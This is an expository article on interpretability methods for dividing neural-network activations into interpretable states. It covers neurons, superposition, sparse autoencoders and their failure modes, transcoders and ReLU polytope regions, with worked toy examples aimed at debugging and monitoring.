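# Dividing neural network activations into interpretable states for debugging and oversight

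## What it means to divide activations into states

A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted, rather than on rules that a programmer wrote. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers and record every intermediate value it computes from an input, but these are long, unlabelled lists that explain very little on their own. Interpretability research tries to explain them, often by dividing the intermediate values into units that a person can name and then check, such as "this text is in Korean" or "the next word should start with a vowel".

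Engineers want to divide a network's activations into interpretable states so they can trace failures to their causes and watch the network in use for signs of anything unusual. Researchers have proposed many ways to make the division but disagree about which units are right. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats even the field's core assumptions as hypotheses without rigorous proof.

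### One token at one layer

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds something to every token's vector and hands on the total. This running total is the residual stream. A layer makes two additions to it: its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each token separately. In symbols, with h for the vector at one token:

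h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the set of numbers that a layer produces for one input, or for one token of it. For example, when a language model processes the text "They moored the boat by the bank", its twelfth layer produces one vector for the token "bank". By that depth, the vector can carry information from "moored" and "boat" as well as from the word itself. The same word in a sentence about mortgages gives a different activation.

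A second place to look is inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The function is often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one of the numbers between the function and the second matrix. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each layer.

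Because the activation function acts on each number separately, the neurons form a "privileged basis", a coordinate system that the network's own arithmetic singles out. It is therefore at least sensible to ask what a single neuron means. The residual stream has no such basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment. If a model's word vectors are scrambled with a matrix and the weights that follow are changed to undo the scrambling, the model is identical but its coordinates are completely different. Nothing in the design gives the 500th number of a residual-stream vector a meaning of its own.

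### Why single neurons are poor units

The obvious way to divide activations is by neuron, working out what each one represents. This sometimes works, as with neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else, but it mostly fails in language models. Anthropic describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

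Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They usually find them by collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most and noticing several unrelated groups. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the neuron alter the model's behaviour on each of the unrelated concepts. Under either definition, an investigator who sees a high value on a polysemantic neuron is left unsure which of its meanings applies.

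Two papers complicate this verdict. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama-3.1-8B that would make a verb agree with its subject. Earlier comparisons had tested the MLP's output, after the second matrix, where the coordinates are not privileged. Using the neurons inside the MLP, before that matrix, made the sets about a hundred times smaller. With a better way of ranking neurons, about 200 of them reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched the same model for groups of neurons that recur across ten million prompts. One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an".

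These results support treating neurons as parts of a group more than as separate units. Removing any one neuron from the group of six barely affects the behaviour, which depends on the group as a whole. However, even with groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of held-out prompts, and for twelve or more layers on 3.3%. They attribute the rest partly to the limits of their search and partly to computations that may not depend on a few neurons.

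### Features as directions, and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong unit, the most popular replacement is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents. The term is hard to define precisely. Elhage and colleagues considered calling any function of the input a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that humans understand, but that would exclude, for example, a chemical structure that a network discovered and nobody had named. They tentatively settled on a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

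The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum, with each feature's direction multiplied by how strongly the feature is present:

activation = x₁·f₁ + x₂·f₂ + x₃·f₃ + …

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent all features as directions in activation space, while the weak form is that they represent only some features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, collect counterexamples to the strong form, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They find the weak form hard to test because success with one feature in one model implies nothing about other features or models. Black and colleagues object that if direction alone determined the meaning, making an activation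 longer should only intensify the same content, but later neurons switch on or off as it grows. When the researchers scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Directions are therefore a working approximation that holds within some range of activation strengths, which the hypothesis does not specify.

Using directions also lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes interference. When one feature is present, the features that overlap with it also appear faintly present or faintly negative. Interference does little harm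 when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent from 90%, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

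Researchers don't yet know whether large language models do the same. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but Barez and colleagues cite work showing that such neurons can also arise in networks with no more features than neurons.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case is a layer with two dimensions that stores three features, spaced 120 degrees apart:

f1 = (1, 0), f2 = (−0.5, 0.866), f3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

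Elhage and colleagues show that this triangle is the best arrangement when three features are equally important and equally sparse. By their measure, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. Neither coordinate has a single meaning. The first is −0.5 for both f2 and f3, and the second is positive for f2 and negative for f3.

Now take two activations. One is 2·f2, a strong dose of a single feature. The other is f1 + f2, two features at ordinary strength. The simplest way to read a feature off an activation is the dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results:

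| Activation | Coordinates | Reading for f1 | Reading for f2 | Reading for f3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·f2 | (−1, 1.732) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| f1 + f2 | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The toy network passes such readings through a ReLU. For 2·f2, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and the answer is exactly right. For f1 + f2, it correctly sets f3 to zero, but f1 and f2 each come out at half their true strength because each lowers the other's reading. The blog post *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* works through the same design with other numbers. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a sum of directions, from linear accessibility, where a simple readout recovers the strengths. This layer fully satisfies the first property but only partly satisfies the second.

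The three directions add up to zero, so the point f1 + f2 can also be described as −1·f3. Ruling out the second description requires assuming that features never have negative strengths. Any method that splits activations into features must depend on some assumption of this kind.

### Sums, regions and circuits

A partition is a rule that divides activations into named units. It is loose if an activation may be a sum of several units, and strict if each activation falls in exactly one unit.

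Describing an activation as a sum of features gives a loose partition. For example, the second activation above is described as "f1 at strength 1, f2 at strength 1". In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions in advance. Researchers usually learn them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions.

A region is a part of activation space whose members count as the same state, and assigning activations to regions gives a strict partition. In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) assigns each activation to the nearest of a set of stored real activations. If f1, f2 and f3 are the stored points and angle measures nearness, 2·f2 falls in the region of f2. The mixture f1 + f2 lies 60 degrees from both f1 and f2, so the rule needs either a tie-break or a fourth region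 for mixtures. Reporting both neighbours would not express the mixture as a sum because, as Rumbelow notes, being near both A and B does not make an activation A + B.

A circuit is a set of network components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. It groups parts of the network's computation rather than activation points. For the toy layer, a circuit might consist of an attention head that writes f1, an MLP that writes f2, and a later neuron that becomes active only when it receives both. The six neurons behind "an" are this kind of group, and they are spread across more than one layer.

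### Ablation, steering, probes and AUROC

Showing that a named unit matters takes an experiment. Ablation removes the unit, or replaces its value with its average, to see how the output changes. The average is often safer, since the network may never produce a value of zero in ordinary use. Shilov and colleagues set their six neurons to zero on prompts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. The median was 4.99, compared with almost nothing for six neurons picked at random. They then kept the six neurons, along with four others that are active on many kinds of prompt, and removed nearly everything else in the six layers that contain them, some 86,000 neurons. The median KL divergence was 0.053.

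Superposition makes ablation less precise. Suppose an experimenter erases everything along f2 from the activation f1 + f2. This leaves (0.75, 0.433), where the reading for f1 is 0.75 instead of the 1 that f1 alone would give, because the erasure also removed part of f1.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. In the best-known case, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. Successful steering does not prove that the direction is the network's only representation of the concept. Steering is also unreliable because directions can drift between layers or languages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

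A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to test whether they contain some piece of information in a readable form. The result depends heavily on the choice of labels. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black stones from white reached 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, so researchers need ablation or steering to test whether the network uses it.

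Probes and other detectors give each example a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well those scores separate positive examples from negative ones. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, then five of the six possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not show what score should trigger an alarm, or how many false alarms that threshold would produce.

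### Two purposes

Someone debugging a network already has runs that failed, and usually has similar runs that succeeded for comparison. They want to find which internal unit is responsible, and a good answer is a unit they can ablate or steer to make the failure go away. For example, if the activation is f1 + f2 in a failing run and 2·f2 in a successful one, they want to know whether f1 causes the failure by itself or only in combination with f2.

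Someone monitoring a network has records of normal runs but may have no example of the fault that matters, so they must check whether a new run differs from the recorded ones. If 2·f2 is typical of those runs and f1 + f2 appears in a new one, they have to decide whether the difference warrants an alarm, which they can do without knowing what f1 means.

In *YASENN*, Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to use a single partition both to explain a classifier's decisions and to detect anomalies. They fitted a decision tree to each layer of the classifier except the last and recorded which leaf of each tree an input reached. The list of leaves is the input's code, and inputs with the same code form a group. To explain a decision, they described what distinguishes the inputs in one group from those in another. To detect anomalies, they proposed flagging any input whose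 code never occurred in the training data, though they warned that an input with a very common code can be anomalous too.

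## Decomposing activations into sparse features

Researchers usually look for feature directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns its dictionary from activations alone, without any labels.

In 2023, Anthropic used this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones that represent DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons scored the features as much easier to interpret. The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary gives a finer view of the layer. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

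### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder and loss

Let h be an activation, a vector of d numbers. An SAE has n latents, where n is usually many times larger than d, and it makes two calculations:

z = σ(W_enc·(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each latent, and the dot product of that row with the activation gives the latent's raw reading. The SAE subtracts a fixed baseline vector, b_dec, at the start and adds it back at the end, while b_enc shifts each latent's reading up or down. The sparsity function σ sets most readings to zero. The result, z, lists the strengths of all n latents.

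The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, usually scaled to length 1. The reconstruction ĥ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus the baseline.

Training adjusts both matrices and both baseline vectors to make a loss as small as possible. In the original design, the loss is:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

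The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of the latents multiplied by a coefficient λ that the experimenter sets. If nothing encouraged sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct activations perfectly in countless ways. Researchers report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once.

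This loss does not measure whether latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, but it would reveal no structure. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature, and good reconstruction does not confirm that it is a real one.

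### Three features through a ReLU encoder

The two-dimensional layer with three features shows what an SAE can do even when its guesses are right. Suppose an SAE has three latents whose encoder rows and decoder columns are exactly f1, f2 and f3, both baseline vectors are zero, and the sparsity rule is a ReLU.

| Activation | Raw readings | Strengths after ReLU | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
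| 2·f2 = (−1, 1.732) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.732) | 0 |
| f1 + f2 = (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.433) | 0.25 |

The SAE activates the right latents in both cases, but interference makes it reconstruct the mixture at half its size. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the mixture's size but would make the SAE reconstruct 2·f2 as 4·f2.

No other encoder weights work in every case either. To read f1 correctly at any strength when it is alone, the first latent's encoder row must have a dot product of 1 with f1. To keep that reading correct when f2 or f3 is also present, the row must have a dot product of 0 with each of them. These dot products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because f1, f2 and f3 add up to zero. The overlaps are much smaller in a layer with thousands of dimensions, but this kind of encoder can't remove them completely.

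### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty increases with the strength of latents as well as their number, which has the side effect of making the SAE underestimate the strength of every feature. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength x, and a latent with strength z already points in exactly the right direction. The loss is (x − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = x − λ/2.

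A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly and the main loss is just the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues found that TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs at the same sparsity, and that the advantage grew with dictionary size.

However, TopK keeps the same number of feature activations for every token, whether the token is a comma or a rare technical term. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature activations across a whole training batch. With k = 64 and 4,096 tokens in a batch, it keeps 262,144 feature activations in total, and a complicated token can have more than 64 of them.

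JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Values below the threshold become zero and those above it pass through unchanged, so a latent can ignore faint interference without weakening its response to the real feature. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes BatchTopK and JumpReLU as nearly equivalent and the best available.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

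An SAE describes the contents of an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder takes the activation h that enters an MLP and computes a prediction ŷ of the MLP's output, so the reconstruction term in its loss becomes ‖MLP(h) − ŷ‖². Each latent's encoder direction determines which inputs activate it, and its decoder direction determines what it adds to the residual stream, so the latent represents a step in the layer's computation. This makes transcoders useful for tracing circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, used transcoders with 163,840 latents for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models.

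A per-layer transcoder approximates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent receives its input at one layer but can help predict the outputs of that layer's MLP and later ones. Training fits all the layers together, and a feature that affects many layers can have a single latent instead of a near-copy in each.

A crosscoder describes several activations with one shared list of latent strengths. The activations may come from different layers, or from two models processing the same text. For models A and B, leaving out the baselines:

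z = σ(W_A·h_A + W_B·h_B), ĥ_A = D_A·z, ĥ_B = D_B·z

Here W_A and W_B are the encoder matrices for the two models, and D_A and D_B are the decoder matrices. If a latent's decoder vector is long in D_A and close to zero in D_B, the latent may represent something that only model A represents. *WriteSAE* (2026) cites work that uses crosscoders this way to look for differences between language models with different architectures.

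### How latents get their names

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and look for what the passages that activate the latent most have in common. The resulting name can be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still scored well because it covered every case where the latent was active, and the scoring gave little weight to cases where the latent was inactive.

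The logit lens instead shows a latent's effect on the output. It multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the ones the latent directly promotes. The method is most informative in late layers, because early latents affect the output mostly through the layers that follow.

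Neither method is practical by hand for millions of latents, so researchers automate the work. One language model reads the activating passages and writes a description, and another uses the description to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored descriptions on 100 active and 100 inactive passages per latent and reported an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

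These scores depend partly on which models write and judge the descriptions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) scored descriptions of the 100 most important latents in an SAE for the language model Pythia-1.4B. The mean AUROC was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the descriptions and a Mistral model judged them, and 0.669 when they swapped roles. A high score is also weak evidence that training found anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.87 for SAEs with frozen random parts and 0.90 for fully trained ones.

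### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, such as "algebra" and "geometry" in place of "mathematics". This happens often. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. One latent was active on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on those that begin with a capital "L". They consider this kind of split mostly harmless, since both latents are easy to recognise and some tasks need the distinction.

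Feature absorption is more serious. It occurs when a latent that seems to represent a general property does not activate in some cases where the property is present, because a more specific latent activates instead. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that detects words starting with "S" well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not activate on the word "short", where a latent for "short" activates instead.

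The researchers checked that the second latent carries the missing information. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the main latent's direction does, but it activates about five times as strongly. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

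Sparsity pressure causes absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for the word "short" is p + c. An SAE with one latent for each direction would need two active latents, with a total strength of 2, to reconstruct it. If the "short" latent instead has the combined direction (p + c)/√2, it can reconstruct the activation exactly at a strength of about 1.41, with the "starts with S" latent switched off for this word.

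Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. In debugging or monitoring, an inactive latent is therefore poor evidence that its feature is absent. Looking at the passages that activate a latent most strongly will not reveal these gaps, because the latent is active in all of them.

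### Hedging and Matryoshka SAEs

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption, but an SAE with too few latents to represent every feature mixes pieces of the missing features into the latents it has. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and traces it to the reconstruction error.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent and its inputs contain two features at right angles, f1 and f2, where f2 occurs only together with f1. f1 occurs alone on 30% of inputs, both occur on 10%, and neither occurs on the rest. If the latent points exactly along f1, the SAE misses f2 on 10% of inputs and its average squared error is 0.1. If the latent is tilted about 17 degrees towards f2, the SAE reconstructs f1 slightly less well but captures part of f2, and its average error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore produces the mixed latent, even though the pure one would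 be easier to interpret.

Hedging can occur whenever two features are correlated, even if neither implies the other. If the correlation is negative, the latent for one feature includes a negative component of the feature that has no latent. To measure hedging in real models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the original latents moved along the new latents' directions. They compared this with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell sharply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero.

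The Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is an attempt to prevent absorption. Its loss adds up the errors of several nested dictionaries. For example, the first 1,000 latents might have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000:

loss = Σₘ (‖h − ĥₘ‖² + λ·Sₘ)

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, which is zero for the TopK versions. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced the design, with dictionary sizes either fixed or drawn at random for each batch. Because the early latents must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, they tend to represent broad features and cannot omit cases that a later, more specific latent would cover.

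However, the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso improved the balance between the two problems by changing how much each nested dictionary counts towards the loss, but both problems remained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs find the same features.

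### Dead latents

Widening the dictionary is the obvious remedy for hedging, but many of the extra latents may stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. They cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. In their own tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents were dead.

Two changes reduced the number of dead latents. The first was to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent begins by detecting the direction it writes. The second was to add another loss term that uses dead latents to predict whatever the active ones failed to reconstruct, so that training still updates them. In the SAE with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. Even so, replacing GPT-4's activations with this SAE's reconstructions worsened the model's predictions to the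 level of a model trained with about 10% of the compute.

### Different runs find different latents

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If SAEs uncovered a network's true features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. They then paired the two SAEs' latents to maximize total similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

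Only 42% of latents were shared between runs with different random seeds for a layer of Pythia-160M with about 32,000 latents, and 30% for a layer of Llama 3 8B with 131,000. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a run's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the most similar latent in another run was active on fragments inside longer words. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, and higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides activation space but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

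A larger study suggests that the disagreement is less damaging than these percentages imply. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They matched latents by decoder direction alone and found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none.

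The unstable latents were less important to the model. Removing them did less damage than removing a quarter as many stable latents, a ratio chosen because unstable latents are rarely active. Their automated descriptions also tended to be about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs cover much the same part of activation space. For example, if a network uses a plane within that space, two runs could describe points on it with pairs of axes rotated relative to each other, so that no axis from one run matches an axis from the other. An investigator could then trust the plane but not the meaning of any one axis.

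The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They kept the number of training steps the same and covered three language models and four SAE designs. The smaller runs soon came close to the reference in reconstruction, but their latents matched it much more slowly. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose:

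| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.20% | 28.42% |
| 25 million | 16.94% | 41.13% |
| 50 million | 28.86% | 47.26% |

Many of the remaining latents had a recognisable partner in the reference SAE, but partners can respond to different things. In one pair with middling similarity, the latent from the 5-million-token run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. The reference is another SAE, so a match with it does not prove that a latent is correct. Ghosh and colleagues recommend using less data when only the SAE's overall behaviour matters, and checking reproducibility whenever a claim depends on individual latents.

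### Massive activations

Debuggers usually start with the latents that matter most to the model's output. Delisle and Tan found that, in many models, these latents are the least reproducible. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, with several seeds for each. They ranked latents by how much zeroing each one worsened the model's next-token predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

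They trace this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Models use them to create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Because these values are so large, most of the variance in a layer's activations can lie along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers they studied, PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

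TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so it does not penalize one way of rebuilding PC1 more than another. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (10, 0). One latent pointing along (1, 0) can rebuild it at strength 10. Two latents pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also rebuild it, at strength 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel out. Training with a different seed produces a different set of such latents. Removing one of the pair leaves (5, ±3.75), where the second coordinate is an error absent from the original activation. Ablating such a latent therefore makes it look very important. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1 did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

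An L1 penalty penalizes the pair more than the single latent, because the pair has a total strength of 12.5 and the single latent has a strength of 10. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2 raised the recurrence rate of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Delisle and Tan's comparison of SAE designs also fits this explanation. The table gives the percentage of each SAE's top 50 latents that recurred in another run.

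| Model | Variance along PC1 | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 | 33.0 | 32.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 97.0 |

This is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents contribute most of a dictionary's effect. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility across whole dictionaries. The relationship reverses among the latents at the very top of the ranking, which are the ones researchers usually examine.

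Massive activations also make reconstruction look better than it is. Nearly all of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B's activations lay along the first principal component, which Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. The SAEs therefore explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

One remedy is to subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of recurring top-50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For crosscoders, tested with four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, it raised the share from 3–4% to 83–93%. For an existing SAE, ranking only the latents that don't overlap with PC1 gave a share of 77.5–96%.

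Better rankings of latents do not always give good control over behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by changing five of the top 50 latents. With the original rankings, they never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Excluding latents that overlap with PC1 raised the success rate to 31.9% in Pythia but only 4.2% in Qwen. Most seed dependence also remains, since only 44–68% of latents across a whole dictionary recur across seeds, with or without the exclusion.

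### Dictionaries in use in 2026

Most researchers use public SAEs rather than training their own. Delisle and Tan measured how strongly PC1 distorts the reported quality of several public collections. They divided the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 by the unexplained share of all variance, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion.

| Collection | Models | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 1.02–1.05 |
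| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.02–1.05 |
| OpenAI's SAEs | GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |
| Qwen Scope | Qwen | 98.8 |

The figure for Qwen Scope comes from applying its SAEs to all activations, although its developers removed extremely large ones before training. Removing about 0.8% of activations brought the ratio down to about 1.03 in the layers Delisle and Tan tested. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation first, and the ratio for one of them rises from 1.03 to 10.9 when measured on the original scale. Users of a public SAE therefore need to prepare activations the same way its developers did.

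Public transcoders cover many of the same models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

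## Dividing activation space into regions and clusters

An SAE describes an activation as a sum of latents. An alternative is to sort activations into regions and treat every activation in a region as the same state. Some methods use the network's neurons to set the boundaries, while others group activations that lie close together.

### On/off patterns in ReLU networks

A network with ReLU neurons already divides its activations into regions. Each neuron is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) defines an input's activation pattern as the list of every hidden neuron's on/off state. The points where a neuron switches form a boundary, and together these boundaries cut the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes.

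No neuron switches on or off within a polytope. Neurons that are on pass their values through unchanged and the rest output zero, so the layers reduce to one matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) adds that, in networks without constant terms, different regions always have different patterns of on and off neurons. A pattern therefore uniquely identifies a region and determines what the network computes there.

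In the two-dimensional layer with three features, suppose that three neurons compute the activation's dot products with f1, f2 and f3 respectively. Each neuron is on in one half of the plane, and their boundaries cut the plane into six wedges of 60 degrees. The activation 2·f2 has the pattern 010 and f1 + f2 has the pattern 110, so this partition distinguishes the single feature from the mixture. Of the eight on/off patterns for three neurons, 111 never occurs and 000 occurs only at the origin, because the three dot products always add up to zero.

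The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A hundred neurons allow about 10³⁰ on/off patterns, and even if most never occur, two inputs will seldom share one. Black and colleagues therefore propose interpreting groups of neighbouring polytopes. Crossing one boundary switches one neuron on or off, so polytopes with similar patterns should transform activations in similar ways. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons whose states differ. For example, the distance between 010 and 110 is 1.

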